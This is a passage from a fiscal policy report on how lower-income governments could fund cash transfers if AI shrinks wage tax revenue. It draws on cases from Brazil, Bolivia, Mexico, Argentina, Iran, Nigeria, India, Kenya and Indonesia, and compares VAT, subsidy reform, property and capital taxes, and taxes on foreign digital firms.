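The cost explains much of the reluctance. Paying R$300 a month to each of Brazil's 213 million people would cost R$767 billion a year, or 5.2% of GDP. This is more than four times the cost of Bolsa Família after the 2026 increase, and it would not fit within the spending limit. India's basic income proposal faced the same problem of cost before it reached parliament. Brazil's politicians could vote for the principle because the law left it to others to find the money.

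### Bolivia's gas money and Maricá's oil money

Renta Dignidad ("dignity pension") has paid Bolivians aged 60 and over since 2008, whether or not they ever had a formal job. The monthly payment rose to Bs 350 in 2019, or Bs 300 for people with a contributory pension. Recipients get thirteen payments a year. By law, the scheme receives 30% of most of the revenue from a tax on oil and gas production, plus dividends from state-owned companies. The money goes into a dedicated fund, which can save any surplus.

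Bolivia raised this tax and took control of its gas industry in 2005 and 2006, just before a long period of high prices. It was the most unequal country in the region in 2005 and now has the lowest income inequality, according to the French development agency AFD (2026). The pension accounts for only part of this change, because the economy also grew and the government introduced other social measures.

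Then the gas began to run out. YPFB (2026), the state oil and gas company, reports that output fell by 47% between 2018 and 2025 and that total public revenue from oil and gas fell from $2.28 billion to $1.01 billion. The tax that helps fund the pension dropped from $1,045 million in 2022 to $469 million in 2025, and YPFB projects $373 million for 2026.

Bolivia's tax revenue from gas fell faster than its gas output. Fundación Jubileo, a Bolivian research foundation, explains that when Bolivia exported 80% of its gas, it taxed most of the gas at export prices. As exports shrank, a growing share went to Bolivian customers at lower prices, so the state had less gas to tax and taxed it at a lower average price.

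The pension costs about $700 million a year at the 2019 payment rates and the old official exchange rate. Thirty per cent of the gas tax would have covered up to 45% of that in 2022 and only 20% in 2025. The government kept paying, but more of the money had to come from dividends, savings or the general budget. These sources were also under pressure because GDP fell by 1.58% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects a further fall of 3.3% in 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Bolivia Recession Confirmed*. Pensioners lost purchasing power too, because inflation reached about 20% in 2025 and the Bs 350 payment had not changed for years.

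Policy contributed to the decline. After 2005, heavier taxes and tighter state control discouraged companies from looking for new gas, and Bolivia used up its existing fields without replacing them. Governments can easily set a tax on economic rent too high, because rent is hard to tell from a normal return. They could make the same mistake with a tax on AI profits.

Maricá, a Brazilian coastal city of about 200,000 people near Rio de Janeiro, can draw on royalties from huge offshore oil fields. In December 2019 it began paying 42,000 residents R$130 a month each in a local digital currency, the mumbuca, which only businesses in the city accept. Recipients must have lived there for three years and have a household income of no more than three minimum wages, so the scheme is not universal, although people often call it a basic income.

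At the original rate, Maricá's payments cost only R$66 million a year. The city can afford them because it receives a lot of oil revenue for its small population. That makes it a poor model for a national government, since Brazil's oil royalties would come to far less per person if everyone got an equal share. Maricá also saves part of its royalties in a fund, so the payments don't depend entirely on next year's oil price.

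### What Mexico's constitutional pension displaced

Mexico pays a pension to almost everyone aged 65 and over, rich or poor. In 2025 it paid 13.2 million people 6,200 pesos (about $350) every two months, El Cronista reports. The payment has risen more than fivefold since 2018, or more than threefold after inflation. Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Criterios Generales de Política Económica* (2026), the finance ministry's plan for the 2027 budget, sets aside 543.5 billion pesos for the pension, or 1.4% of GDP and 8.7% of tax revenue. The ministry expects 96.8% of older people to receive it.

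The pension has been a constitutional right since 2020, and a 2024 reform extended similar protection to other social programmes. *Puntos más relevantes del Paquete Económico 2027*, an analysis by the Mexican bank Banco Base, describes these payments as rights that no longer depend on a budget decision. The constitutional reforms also bar the government from cutting the pension's budget in real terms, and the 2027 budget keeps it almost exactly level.

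Mexico collected more from its existing taxes, largely through stricter enforcement, and didn't introduce a new one to pay for its transfers. But between 2018 and the 2027 budget, federal spending grew by 26.7% after inflation while revenue grew by 20.5%, according to IMCO (2026), a Mexican think tank. The gap between them almost doubled, to 1.36 trillion pesos.

México, ¿cómo vamos? (2025), which tracks the economy, argues that the pension raises many households' incomes but displaces other spending priorities. Critics usually cite health. The 2026 health budget was 4.7% below what the government spent in 2024, according to CIEP (2025), a budget research centre. But the 2027 budget plans a 10.7% increase, which would ease the pressure on health spending.

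The effect on investment may last longer. IMCO calculates that Mexico plans to spend 1.03 trillion pesos on its priority social programmes in 2027 and the same amount on public investment. Public investment is then due to fall from 2.6% of GDP to 1.8% in 2028 and 1.5% in 2032. Banco Base finds that these cuts make up almost all of the spending reduction the government plans by 2032, because so much other spending is hard to cut.

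The main reason is the government's other commitments, rather than the old-age pension. Contributory pensions cost more than three times as much as the old-age pension, interest takes 4.0% of GDP, and the government still has to support Pemex, the indebted state oil company. Together, pensions of both kinds, social programmes and interest take up 70.9% of tax revenue. With fewer other commitments, the government could honour a guarantee worth 1.4% of GDP much more easily.

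A shortfall in income taxes may soon test the guarantee in Mexico. In the first seven months of 2026, income tax receipts fell by 6.0% after inflation, and total tax revenue didn't grow. Banco Base doesn't link this to AI. The 2027 budget still assumes tax revenue will grow by 5.9%. If revenue only keeps up with inflation, Mexico will collect about 350 billion pesos less than planned, which is almost two-thirds of the cost of the old-age pension.

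Mexico's government has already found it hard to cut spending elsewhere. In April 2026 it planned to cut programme spending (which excludes interest and most payments to states) by 6.8% in 2027 while sparing constitutional obligations, according to Gaceta Parlamentaria (2026). By September it was proposing a 1.0% increase instead and had raised its deficit target from 3.5% to 3.9% of GDP. Two of the three big rating agencies now rate Mexico one step above the level at which many institutional investors must stop buying a country's bonds.

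### Argentina's child allowance and the problem of inflation

Argentina's universal child allowance, introduced in 2009, pays informal and unemployed workers for each child under 18, and covers about 4 million children. The social security agency funds it from formal workers' payroll contributions, taxes reserved for the agency and returns on assets once held in private pension accounts. A smaller labour tax base would therefore weaken the allowance's funding, even though its recipients pay no payroll tax. The allowance's budget is also harder to protect in real terms when prices double within a year.

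At first the government decided each increase. Congress made the increases automatic in 2015, and politicians have changed the formula several times since. The 2021 formula raised the allowance every three months, based half on wages and half on the agency's tax revenue per benefit. This protected the agency's budget, but when inflation passed 200% in 2023, wages and tax revenue lagged behind prices, so the allowance bought less. The government doubled the allowance in January 2024 and then began raising it every month in line with inflation from two months earlier.

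The delay matters a great deal when inflation is high. If prices rise by 10% a month, an allowance that changes every three months loses a quarter of its value before the next increase. An allowance raised monthly with a two-month delay is 17% lower than if it had kept up with prices. If prices rise by 2% a month, the same delay leaves it only 4% lower.

If AI reduced wages, the 2021 formula would have the same drawback for recipients as a dividend tied to tax revenue. Indexing transfers to prices avoids this but leaves the treasury to cover the whole shortfall.

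### Which kinds of financing lasted

Transfers costing around 1% to 1.5% of GDP have survived several changes of government in Brazil, Bolivia and Mexico. Each started with a defined group of recipients and an amount that the state could pay that year. Brazil's 2004 basic income law had neither. The country's emergency aid was funded by borrowing and had no permanent source of money to replace it.

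A transfer programme can survive a loss of revenue and still leave its recipients worse off, depending on who bears the loss. Suppose the example country spends 1.2% of GDP, or $3.6 billion, on a transfer and $41.4 billion on everything else, and pays for it all with taxes. If half of formal wages then disappear and the state cannot tax any of the resulting profit, it loses $7.2 billion a year.

| How the state treats the transfer | Transfer after the loss | Change in other spending |
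|---|---|---|
| Cuts it in line with the rest of the budget | $3.0 billion | −16% |
| Protects it by law | $3.6 billion | −17% |
| Funds it from a fixed share of wage taxes | $1.8 billion | −13% |
| Borrows to cover the whole loss | $3.6 billion | None, but debt grows by 2.4% of GDP a year |

Legally protecting one transfer of this size would cut other programmes by only about one percentage point more than they would have been cut anyway. But if the country had already committed 70% of its revenue, roughly as Mexico has, the remaining $13.5 billion would have to shrink by more than half. A ministry that wants to guarantee a transfer should first add up how much it has already promised to pay whatever happens.

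Tying a transfer to wage taxes hurts recipients most if AI shrinks those taxes. Relying on a gas tax did similar damage in Bolivia, where there were warning signs years before the recession. A government that earmarks a revenue source for a transfer can publish the share of the transfer's cost that the source covers each year, and look for other money as soon as that share starts to fall.

The early signs are less obvious when a transfer depends on the general budget, because total spending on it may look stable. Brazil's budget for Bolsa Família hardly changed between 2026 and the first draft for 2027, while inflation reduced the value of the minimum payment and eligible families waited to join. Counting those families every month and reporting the payment's value after inflation would show the cut while it was happening. Mexico's pensioners face no such cut, so the early signs there would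 be in the investment budget, where a cancelled water main or power line may go unnoticed until the supply fails.

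## Raising more from consumption, subsidies, property and capital at home

If taxes on wages bring in less, a government can raise money at home by taxing what people buy, ending subsidies, or taxing property and capital. To compare these options, a finance ministry should ask whether the money keeps coming in when wages fall, whether a weak tax office can collect it, and who ends up paying. This table ranks five options for the example country, from most to least promising.

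| Source | Possible yield (% of GDP) | If half of formal wages disappear | Collection | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three more points of VAT | 0.95 | Falls to about 0.86 | Fairly easy at ports, wholesalers and large shops | Mostly better-off people where the poor shop informally |
| Ending fuel subsidies, after compensation | 0.63 | Changes little | Easy, because the state sets the price | Heavy fuel users |
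| A 10% tax on interest, dividends and rent | 0.50 | Could rise | Easy through banks and large companies | Mostly the rich |
| A 1% property tax | 0.40 | May fall with property prices | Slow, because it needs a register and valuations | Property owners |
| A 1% tax on large fortunes | 0.15 | Could rise | Hard | The richest |

The yields are illustrative and depend on the assumptions explained below. Together, the five options would raise about 2.6% of GDP. If half of formal wages disappeared and the example country could tax none of the resulting profit, it would lose tax revenue worth 2.41% of GDP, so very little would be left for a transfer.

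### Why Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes

Korinek and Lockwood argue that consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as AI reduces labour's share of income. They start from what a household can afford over its lifetime. Leaving transfers aside, and with all amounts in today's value:

(1 + τ) × lifetime spending = starting wealth + lifetime wages

A consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as taxing wages and starting wealth at a rate of τ ÷ (1 + τ). A 25% consumption tax is equivalent to a 20% tax on both. If wages disappear, a wage tax raises nothing, but a consumption tax still collects from people who live off their wealth.

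A tax on the income from capital penalises people who wait before spending. If someone saves $100 for 20 years at 5% a year, the savings grow to $265 without tax, but to only $199 with a 30% tax on each year's return. A constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever people spend. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax, adjust the wage tax to keep the reward for work unchanged, and leave nobody worse off.

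That proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that differences in people's earning power never change. Neither assumption holds for a clerk who loses her job to AI, because her earning power has collapsed and no bank will lend to her. The model also has no foreign countries, so all owners in it spend their money where the government can tax it.

Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that evasion, administrative costs and home production limit how high a consumption tax can go. When the tax reaches that limit, the best policy in their model also includes some tax on the normal return to capital. They estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a uniform consumption tax of about 37.5%. The example country needs less revenue relative to GDP, so a 21% rate would be enough if the state could tax all consumption. If it collected only 45% of what a tax on all consumption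 would yield, the rate would have to be 48%.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes. He is less convinced that they should spend the money on a basic income and suggests subsidising work instead, through negative tax rates. That would be difficult in a country where most workers are informal, because the state would need to know their wages to top them up.

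### What three more points of VAT would raise

VAT efficiency is the VAT a country collects divided by what its standard rate would raise if all consumption paid it. Exemptions, evasion and untaxed small shops all reduce it. With efficiency of 45% and consumption worth 70% of GDP, three more points of VAT would bring the example country:

3% × 70% × 45% = 0.95% of GDP

That is $2.8 billion a year, enough to pay everyone about $2.40 a month or the poorest 40% about $5.90.

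If half of formal wages disappeared, consumption would fall from 70% of GDP to 63.4%, and the three points would raise 0.86% of GDP. A new wage tax would lose half its revenue.

If the owners live in the country and spend 40% of their extra profit after company tax, consumption recovers to 66.8% of GDP and the three points raise 0.90% of GDP. If they live in London or San Francisco, the example country can't tax their spending. VAT on imported digital services would tax some of what consumers pay foreign AI companies, but not what the owners of those companies buy in their own countries.

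Transfer recipients also pay VAT, but this recovers little of a transfer's cost. If consumption taxes average 10 cents on the dollar, the state gets back at most 10 cents of each dollar it pays out, and less if recipients buy from untaxed stalls.

A government can also raise more VAT without increasing the rate. If the example country's standard rate were 15%, improving efficiency from 45% to 55% would bring in an extra 1.05% of GDP, slightly more than raising the rate by three points would. It would also avoid some of the economic loss that a higher rate causes by distorting people's choices. Korinek and Lockwood note that this loss tends to grow with the square of the tax rate. Going from 15% to 18% would therefore increase it by 44%, for at most 20% more VAT.

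### Who pays consumption taxes

Bachas, Gadenne and Jensen (2023), in *Informality, Consumption Taxes and Redistribution*, challenge the idea that consumption taxes are regressive in developing countries. Economists have usually called these taxes regressive because the poor spend nearly everything they earn, so the taxes take a larger share of their income. The paper uses spending diaries from about 400,000 households in 32 countries, mainly in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. The diaries recorded where people bought each item. The researchers assumed that supermarkets and specialised shops charge tax, while market stalls and corner shops don't, and counted home-grown food as untaxed.

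This is a simplification, but it matches what they could check. In Mexico's retail census, only 9.5% of traditional stores reported paying VAT.

In every country, richer households did less of their shopping informally. In Rwanda, informal purchases and home production made up 90% of consumption for the poorest tenth and 70% for the richest. In Mexico, the shares were 55% and 25%. On average, a household that spent 10% more had an informal share one percentage point lower.

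Bachas and colleagues then simulated a uniform tax that raised revenue equal to 10% of all consumption, the same average rate as in the example country. The richest fifth paid twice the share of their income that the poorest fifth did. The ratio was 3.5 in the sample's poorest countries and 1.3 in its richest.

Exempting food, as most developing countries do at least partly, raised the average ratio only from 2 to 2.2. Poor people get much of their food from their own fields or from stalls that charge no tax, so the exemption mostly lowers prices for supermarket customers.

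Stallholders might still raise their prices when VAT goes up, since some of their stock comes from taxed wholesalers. Bachas and colleagues tested this with a 2014 reform in Mexico that raised VAT from 11% to 16% near the borders, while the rest of the country stayed at 16%. Modern stores passed on 75% of the increase. Traditional stores passed on about 16%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When the researchers applied these figures to all 32 countries, the richest tenth still paid a rate 70% higher than the poorest tenth.

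Mexico may not be typical, because its traditional stores buy only about 10% of their supplies from VAT-registered firms. In a country where stalls mostly sell imported rice and cooking oil, poor customers would bear more of the tax, but they would still pay none on food they grow themselves.

This makes it less attractive to force every stall to charge VAT. The state would collect more, but from poorer people. Removing exemptions on purchases at supermarkets, private clinics and hotels would raise money with less harm to the poor.

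VAT revenue could also fall by more than spending when wages fall, because people who spend less tend to buy a larger share of their goods from informal sellers. Suppose a clerk buys 60% of her goods in taxed shops, then loses her job and halves her spending. If she starts shopping like other people at her new spending level, the taxed share falls to about 53%, and the VAT she pays drops by 56% rather than 50%.

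### Refunding VAT to poor households

In countries where poor people do much of their shopping in supermarkets, governments can return some of the VAT to them. Brazil plans to do this as part of a VAT reform that Congress approved in 2023. The reform merges five taxes into a VAT with one federal part and another for states and municipalities, and will take full effect by 2033.

*Brazil's VAT Reform* (Cebreiro Gomez and Kolerus, 2026) simulates the new tax using a 2017-18 household survey. With all its reliefs, the tax would take 23% of the poorest tenth's income, about 14% from most middle-income households and 9% from the richest tenth. As a share of spending, the poorest would pay less (16%) than middle- and upper-income households (about 23%).

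This explains much of the apparent conflict with Bachas and colleagues, who used spending as a stand-in for income. Both measures have problems. Measuring against one year's income ignores the tax that rich people will pay when they spend their savings. The poorest Brazilians report spending more than they earn, probably because surveys miss some of their income, so their tax burden looks too heavy as a share of income.

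The refund goes to families on the national register of poor households whose income per person is below half the minimum wage. When the finance ministry presented the plan in 2024, that meant 29.1 million families, or 73.5 million people, a third of the population, according to slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house. Buyers must identify themselves when they pay. They get the refund later as cash or, for some services, as a discount on the bill (Reforma Tributária, 2025).

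The government refunds all of the federal VAT and 20% of the state and municipal VAT on electricity, water, gas and telecommunications. On most other purchases, it refunds 20% of both. With a 28% total VAT, a family that buys R$100 of electricity pays R$28 in tax and gets back about R$13. If it spends the same R$100 on clothes, it gets back R$5.60.

Refunds are a cheap way to help the poor because nobody else receives them. Cebreiro Gomez and Kolerus calculated the VAT rate Brazil would need to raise the same revenue under different designs:

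| Design | Standard VAT rate needed |
|---|---|
| One rate, no reliefs | 21.5% |
| With the approved refunds only | 21.8% |
| With the reduced rates only | 23.9% |
| With the zero rates and exemptions only | 24.3% |
| The approved combination | 27.9% |

The reduced rates leave the poor worse off, because much of the benefit goes to richer people and everyone has to pay a higher standard rate as a result. Brazil kept these reliefs largely because the industries that already had them lobbied hard. In the simulation, giving poor families a full refund and removing all other reliefs would raise the poorest tenth's income by up to 25%, although under-reporting of income exaggerates this figure.

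Refunds can fail if people don't claim them. If only half of eligible households claimed them, the new tax would take about three percentage points more of the poorest tenth's income. An earlier refund scheme in São Paulo had very little effect, partly because people were embarrassed to ask for invoices and worried that the authorities would cross-check their data.

A fixed payment would suit the example country better than a refund based on receipts, because stallholders don't give receipts. It would also be simpler, and Colombia already makes one to poor households. If the poorest 40% do 20% of all spending, and the taxed share of their spending is two-thirds of the average, they would pay about 13% of the extra VAT, or $9.50 each a year. Returning that money would cost 0.13% of GDP and leave 0.82% for other uses.

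### Iran's exchange of cheap fuel for cash

Some governments hold fuel prices below what the fuel would sell for abroad. Ending such a subsidy raises money without a new tax, and the state can use some of it to compensate people hurt by the higher prices. Iran attempted this in December 2010. Its subsidies were worth more than $70 billion a year, or over $900 a person.

Iran's government raised energy and bread prices by 2 to 9 times, according to Salehi-Isfahani (2014) in *Iran's subsidy reform from promise to disappointment*. *Iran*, by Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011), puts the largest increases at 20 times. In return, the state paid 455,000 rials a month for each person, then worth about $45. It had wanted to pay only poorer people but couldn't find a reliable way to identify them. Soon about 95% of the population was receiving the money.

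The government also timed the first payments well, depositing them in people's bank accounts before prices rose but blocking withdrawals until the day of the increase. Iranians could therefore see the compensation before paying more for fuel. The reform began without major unrest, although protests by truckers made the government limit the rise in diesel prices.

Cash was better for the poor than cheap energy. The richest tenth had received about 2.5 times as much subsidy per person as the poorest tenth, and about 15 times as much petrol subsidy. But the subsidised goods took a larger share of poor people's budgets, so raising prices without compensation would have hurt them most. Between 2009 and 2012, the share of Iranians below Salehi-Isfahani's poverty line fell from 10.2% to 5.1%, even though the median person's spending didn't grow.

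But the government had promised more than it collected. In 2012-13, the higher prices brought in 303 trillion rials and the payments cost 413 trillion. The government printed money to fill the gap, which was about 1.1% of GDP. On those figures, the payments cost about 4% of GDP, the same share that giving everyone $10 a month would cost in the example country. A payment of about 333,000 rials would have matched the revenue that year.

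Printing money added to inflation, although tighter international sanctions and a collapsing currency caused much of it. By 2014, prices had risen by 120%, so a payment of 455,000 rials had lost more than half its value. Parliament had also frozen energy prices, so the subsidy that the payments were meant to replace was growing again. Nikou and Glenn report that the government was still struggling to finance the payments in 2015.

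In January 2026, a dollar cost 1.46 million rials, according to OPB's *Security forces clash with protesters in Iran’s main market* (2026). At that rate, the original payment would have been worth 31 cents. The government had just ended a subsidised exchange rate for most imports, which had cost $10 billion a year, and promised to redirect that money to direct payments, according to Annahar's *Iran announces $7 monthly payment amid protests over economic crisis*. Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests* reports that each person would get about $7 a month, which they could spend only on certain goods.

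If about 90 million people received Iran's $7 monthly payment, it would cost some $7.6 billion a year, less than the promised saving. But protesters mocked the amount and the unrest continued, according to *Iran’s $7 monthly payments fail to ease spiraling economic unrest* (Ma, 2026). Their grievances went well beyond the payment, and after years of inflation they had little reason to expect it to keep its value.

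If fuel subsidies cost the example country 1.5% of GDP, or $45 a person, and their benefits were spread as unequally as Iran's, someone in the poorest tenth would get roughly $26 a year from them. Paying everyone that much would cost 0.87% of GDP and leave 0.63% for the budget. To avoid Iran's mistake, the ministry could cap total payments at a fixed share of what it actually saved.

### Nigeria's missing payments

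Nigeria made the opposite mistake when it ended fuel subsidies in 2023. It planned cash transfers for 15 million households but had enrolled only 9.2 million by spring 2026, according to the IMF's *Nigeria* (2026). Those households had received at most three payments of 25,000 naira, each worth about $18. Even if every enrolled household received all three, the payments would total about 690 billion naira, or 0.16% of one year's GDP.

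The poverty rate rose from 56% in 2023 to an estimated 63% in 2025. Ending the subsidy was one of several causes. The currency also lost much of its value, food prices soared and violence kept farmers from their fields. The payments were far too small and too slow to protect many people.

The savings from ending Nigeria's petrol subsidy are also hard to trace. The World Bank's *Bringing the Reform Gains Home* (2025) finds that the gross revenue Nigeria's governments share rose from 7.6% of GDP in the first eight months of 2024 to 9.5% a year later, partly because the subsidy had ended. By the IMF's broader measure, total government revenue fell from 10.8% of GDP in 2024 to 10.2% in 2025. The two measures cover different things, and large deductions come out of the shared revenue before it is distributed. The IMF's *How Nigeria Can Unleash its Economic Potential* (2025) urges Nigeria to make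 sure the subsidy savings reach the budget and to get the cash transfers working before raising tax rates.

The same order makes sense for VAT. People pay the higher prices from the first day, and they have no reason to trust a promise of compensation if the last one was broken.

### Land, property and natural resources

Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood therefore consider unimproved land one of the best things to tax, and an even more valuable source of revenue if labour's share of income falls. Most countries instead tax property, including buildings, which is easier to explain to owners but discourages some construction.

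In practice, property taxes raise little. In Brazil, they supply about a tenth of state and municipal tax revenue, or roughly 0.9% of GDP, according to Cebreiro Gomez and Kolerus. Brazil is richer than most of the countries considered here and has more experience collecting tax, but its local governments still rely mainly on taxing sales, partly because property taxes cost more to administer.

Suppose property in the example country is worth $600 billion, or twice its GDP. A 1% tax on all of it would raise $6 billion. But if the state has registered only half of the property by value, officials value that half at 50% of its market price, and owners pay 80% of what they owe, the tax raises $1.2 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. Updating the valuations to market prices would double this without changing the rate.

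Local politicians may resist doing so, because property owners notice a large annual bill more than they notice VAT. Some owners also have little cash. The unemployed clerk, for example, may own a flat in a good district. A government could let her postpone the tax until she sells it. If many of her neighbours lost their jobs too, flats there would become cheaper and the tax would raise less.

Countries with oil, gas or minerals can collect more revenue. Nigeria's government raised 3.1% of GDP from oil and gas in 2025, almost a third of its total revenue. This money doesn't depend on domestic wages, and the state can collect it from a few large companies. But it rises and falls with world prices, and reserves can run out, as Bolivia's have begun to.

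### Taxing capital income and wealth

If AI moves income from wages to profits, a tax on capital income collects more as wage taxes collect less. Korinek and Lockwood find that if a government can't raise consumption taxes further and can't separate rent from the normal return on capital, rent justifies a higher tax on both. Most lower-income states are closer to this position than to one in which a consumption tax alone would be enough.

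Nearly all countries tax dividends, interest and company profits, whatever economic theory recommends, and Weinzierl thinks this helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. A government that raised VAT on displaced workers while leaving the owners' gains alone might struggle to get the increase through parliament.

Taxes on profit also tend to be lower for small traders. Bachas and colleagues compared company taxes with presumptive taxes on small businesses, both expressed as a share of profit. Across 20 developing countries, the company rate was on average 5.3 times the presumptive rate. So if sellers pass these taxes on in their prices, supermarket customers, who are better off, pay more tax than people who buy from stalls.

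Capital income is easiest to tax when a bank or a large company pays it, because the payer can deduct the tax first, as an employer does with wages. Suppose residents of the example country receive interest, dividends and rent worth 10% of GDP, and half of it comes from such payers. A new 10% tax on that half would raise 0.5% of GDP. If AI then increased residents' dividends by 4% of GDP, the tax would raise another 0.4% of GDP. The state would collect much less from landlords who take rent in cash, or from owners who leave their profits inside a company.

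A wealth tax reaches people who hold large assets without paying themselves an income, but the state has to find and value everything they own. Even a low rate can take a large share of the return, since a 1% tax on an asset that earns 5% a year takes a fifth of what it earns.

Suppose the example country's largest fortunes add up to $90 billion, or 30% of GDP. A 1% wealth tax would raise 0.3% of GDP if the owners declared everything, and 0.15% if they moved half of it abroad or hid it. If the missing $45 billion had earned 5% a year and the state had taxed that income at 10%, the state would also lose $225 million a year in income tax, half of what the wealth tax raised.

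## Taxing foreign digital and AI companies where their customers are

Domestic taxes on profit and wealth do little to reach an AI company that sells from abroad. A country can generally tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has an office or other fixed place of business there, which tax treaties call a permanent establishment. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) traces this system to the League of Nations, which produced the first model treaties in 1928. A company that wanted many foreign customers then usually needed a warehouse or sales office near them, but an AI company can serve them without either.

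The bank that replaced clerks with software pays $20 million a year to a Californian supplier that owes the example country no company tax. The bank also deducts the payment from its own taxable profit, so the country collects no company tax on that money from either company.

Opening a local office might change little. The supplier's subsidiary could sell to the bank and pay most of the money to its parent as a licence fee for the model and the brand. The subsidiary would deduct the fee and report a small profit.

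### Four ways to tax the same bill

VAT on imported services works differently for households and businesses. When a household buys a chatbot subscription, the foreign company adds VAT to the bill and sends it to the tax office, usually after registering online. When a VAT-registered business buys the same service, it normally charges itself the tax and claims it back in the same return, so the state collects nothing. Banks usually can't claim it back, because most countries exempt financial services from VAT and an exempt seller can't reclaim the tax on what it buys. At a 15% rate, a bank with a $20 million bill for imported AI services would owe $3 million.

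Under a digital services tax, a digital firm above a size threshold works out its gross revenue from users in a country and pays a percentage of it. At 3%, the supplier would owe $600,000 on the bank's payment, whether or not it made a profit. A 3% rate is equivalent to a 15% profit tax for a company that keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, and to a 60% profit tax for one that keeps 5%.

Under a withholding tax, the customer collects the tax. A local bank that owes a Californian company $20 million deducts 10%, sends the company $18 million and pays $2 million to its own government. This suits a weak tax office because it deals with the local bank rather than the foreign company. It works badly for households, who pay by card and won't file a return for a $20 subscription, though a government could ask card companies to deduct the tax.

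The last option is to change the definition of a taxable presence. Under a significant economic presence rule, a foreign company becomes liable for profit tax once its local sales or user numbers pass a threshold, even if it has no office in the country. The tax office then has to decide how much profit the company made there. Kenya assumes a profit of 10% of local turnover and taxes it at 30%, which works out at 3% of turnover. Nigeria assumes 20%, so its tax is 6% of turnover. These are profit taxes in name, but they work much like digital services taxes because the company's real profit doesn't affect the bill.

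The UN's model tax treaty has a formula that does depend on real profit, in an article numbered 12B:

taxable profit = 30% × local revenue × the company's overall profit margin

If the supplier's margin is 20%, its taxable profit on the bank's payment is $1.2 million, and a 30% tax raises $360,000. If the supplier makes a loss, it owes nothing.

| Tax | Who sends the money to the tax office | Tax on the $20 million | Main weakness |
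|---|---|---|---|
| 15% VAT | The bank | $3.0 million | Most other businesses can reclaim it |
| 3% digital services tax | The supplier | $0.6 million | The United States threatens tariffs |
| 10% withholding tax | The bank | $2.0 million | Many treaties forbid it |
| 30% profit tax, UN formula | The supplier | $0.36 million | Raises nothing from a loss-making company |

### What these taxes have raised

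India introduced its equalisation levy in June 2016. Indian businesses that bought online advertising from foreign companies had to withhold 6% of the payment. In April 2020 the government added a 2% levy on foreign companies' online sales to Indian customers, which the companies had to pay themselves. Receipts grew from about Rs 3 billion in the first year to Rs 11 billion in 2019-20, and to roughly Rs 40 billion in 2021-22.

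That was still less than 0.02% of India's GDP. It would have paid for about nine days of the cash transfers to women that twelve Indian states planned for 2025-26. India ended the 2% levy in August 2024 and the 6% levy in April 2025, under pressure from the United States.

Kenya introduced a 1.5% digital services tax in 2021 and replaced it in December 2024 with a significant economic presence tax, which doubled the charge on turnover. Nigeria's published totals for company tax and VAT from foreign firms cover every industry, so they don't show how much its rules for digital companies raise.

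Indonesia began requiring foreign digital companies to charge VAT in 2020, and annual receipts rose from Rp 0.7 trillion that year to Rp 8.4 trillion in 2024. The 2024 receipts were about 0.04% of GDP, more than twice the share that India's levy raised at its peak. At Indonesia's 11% VAT rate, these receipts imply that the companies in the scheme sold services worth about 0.35% of GDP. That figure excludes royalties and other fees that businesses pay outside the scheme, but it suggests that a digital tax in most lower-income countries would start from a narrow base.

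### Who paid

Customers pay VAT as a line on the bill. They can also end up paying digital services taxes, which governments usually present as taxes on the companies. After Britain introduced a 2% tax and Austria a 5% one, Google added surcharges at the same rates to the bills for advertisements shown in those countries. It later added 2% for advertisements shown in India.

Advertisers may not bear the whole cost of a surcharge, because Google sells much of its advertising by auction and advertisers who expect the surcharge can bid less. In theory, a company with no running costs would have no reason to raise its price in response to a 3% tax on revenue, because the price that maximises its revenue also maximises the 97% it keeps. AI companies have more reason to pass on part of the tax, because they have running costs: every answer uses computing power.

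Many foreign suppliers insist on contracts that make the customer bear any withholding tax, so that they still receive the full price. The bank would then have to pay $22.2 million, including $2.2 million in tax, for its supplier to receive $20 million. It can usually deduct the extra cost from its taxable profit, so the government loses some company tax.

A foreign supplier is more likely to pass a tax on to its customers if its own government taxes the same income. If that government gives it credit for the foreign tax, the supplier pays less at home and has less need to raise its price. ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* points out that most big exporting countries don't give this credit for remote services unless a treaty requires it. A tax that a country imposes without a treaty is therefore more likely to raise prices for its own businesses.

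### What the example country could collect

Suppose the example country's residents pay foreign digital firms 1% of GDP, or $3 billion a year. Indonesia's VAT receipts suggest this is high for now. A 3% levy on these payments would raise 0.03% of GDP, and a 10% withholding tax would raise 0.10%.

In the severe case, wages worth 10% of GDP disappear. If half of that money goes to foreign AI companies, payments abroad rise from 1% of GDP to 6%.

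| Tax revenue (% of GDP) | Payments of 1% of GDP | Payments of 6% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% VAT | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 3% digital services tax | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 10% withholding tax | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 30% profit tax, UN formula | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The VAT figures assume that households and exempt businesses, which can't reclaim the tax, make two-fifths of today's payments and a fifth of the additional ones. The last row assumes a 20% profit margin. Adding the rows together could overstate what a government would collect, because treaties may make it choose between the taxes, and a company facing all four might stop selling in the country.

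The withholding tax does best by far, but the calculation assumes the state collects it on every payment. If households make payments worth 0.3% of GDP by card and nobody withholds tax on them, today's yield falls from 0.10% of GDP to 0.07%.

Even a withholding tax that raised 0.6% of GDP would replace only a little over a third of the lost revenue. This assumes that the other half of the lost wages becomes profit that the country can tax, which leaves a loss of 1.66% of GDP before the withholding tax. The state would collect 10 cents on each dollar sent to an AI company, compared with the 24.1 cents it used to collect on each dollar of formal wages. Shared among everyone in the country, the $1.8 billion raised by the withholding tax would come to $1.50 a month each.

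### A simulated economy that rents its AI from abroad

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares taxes in a country where foreigners own the AI. The model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and it runs for 600 periods. Every payment by one party is income for another, so money can't appear or vanish.

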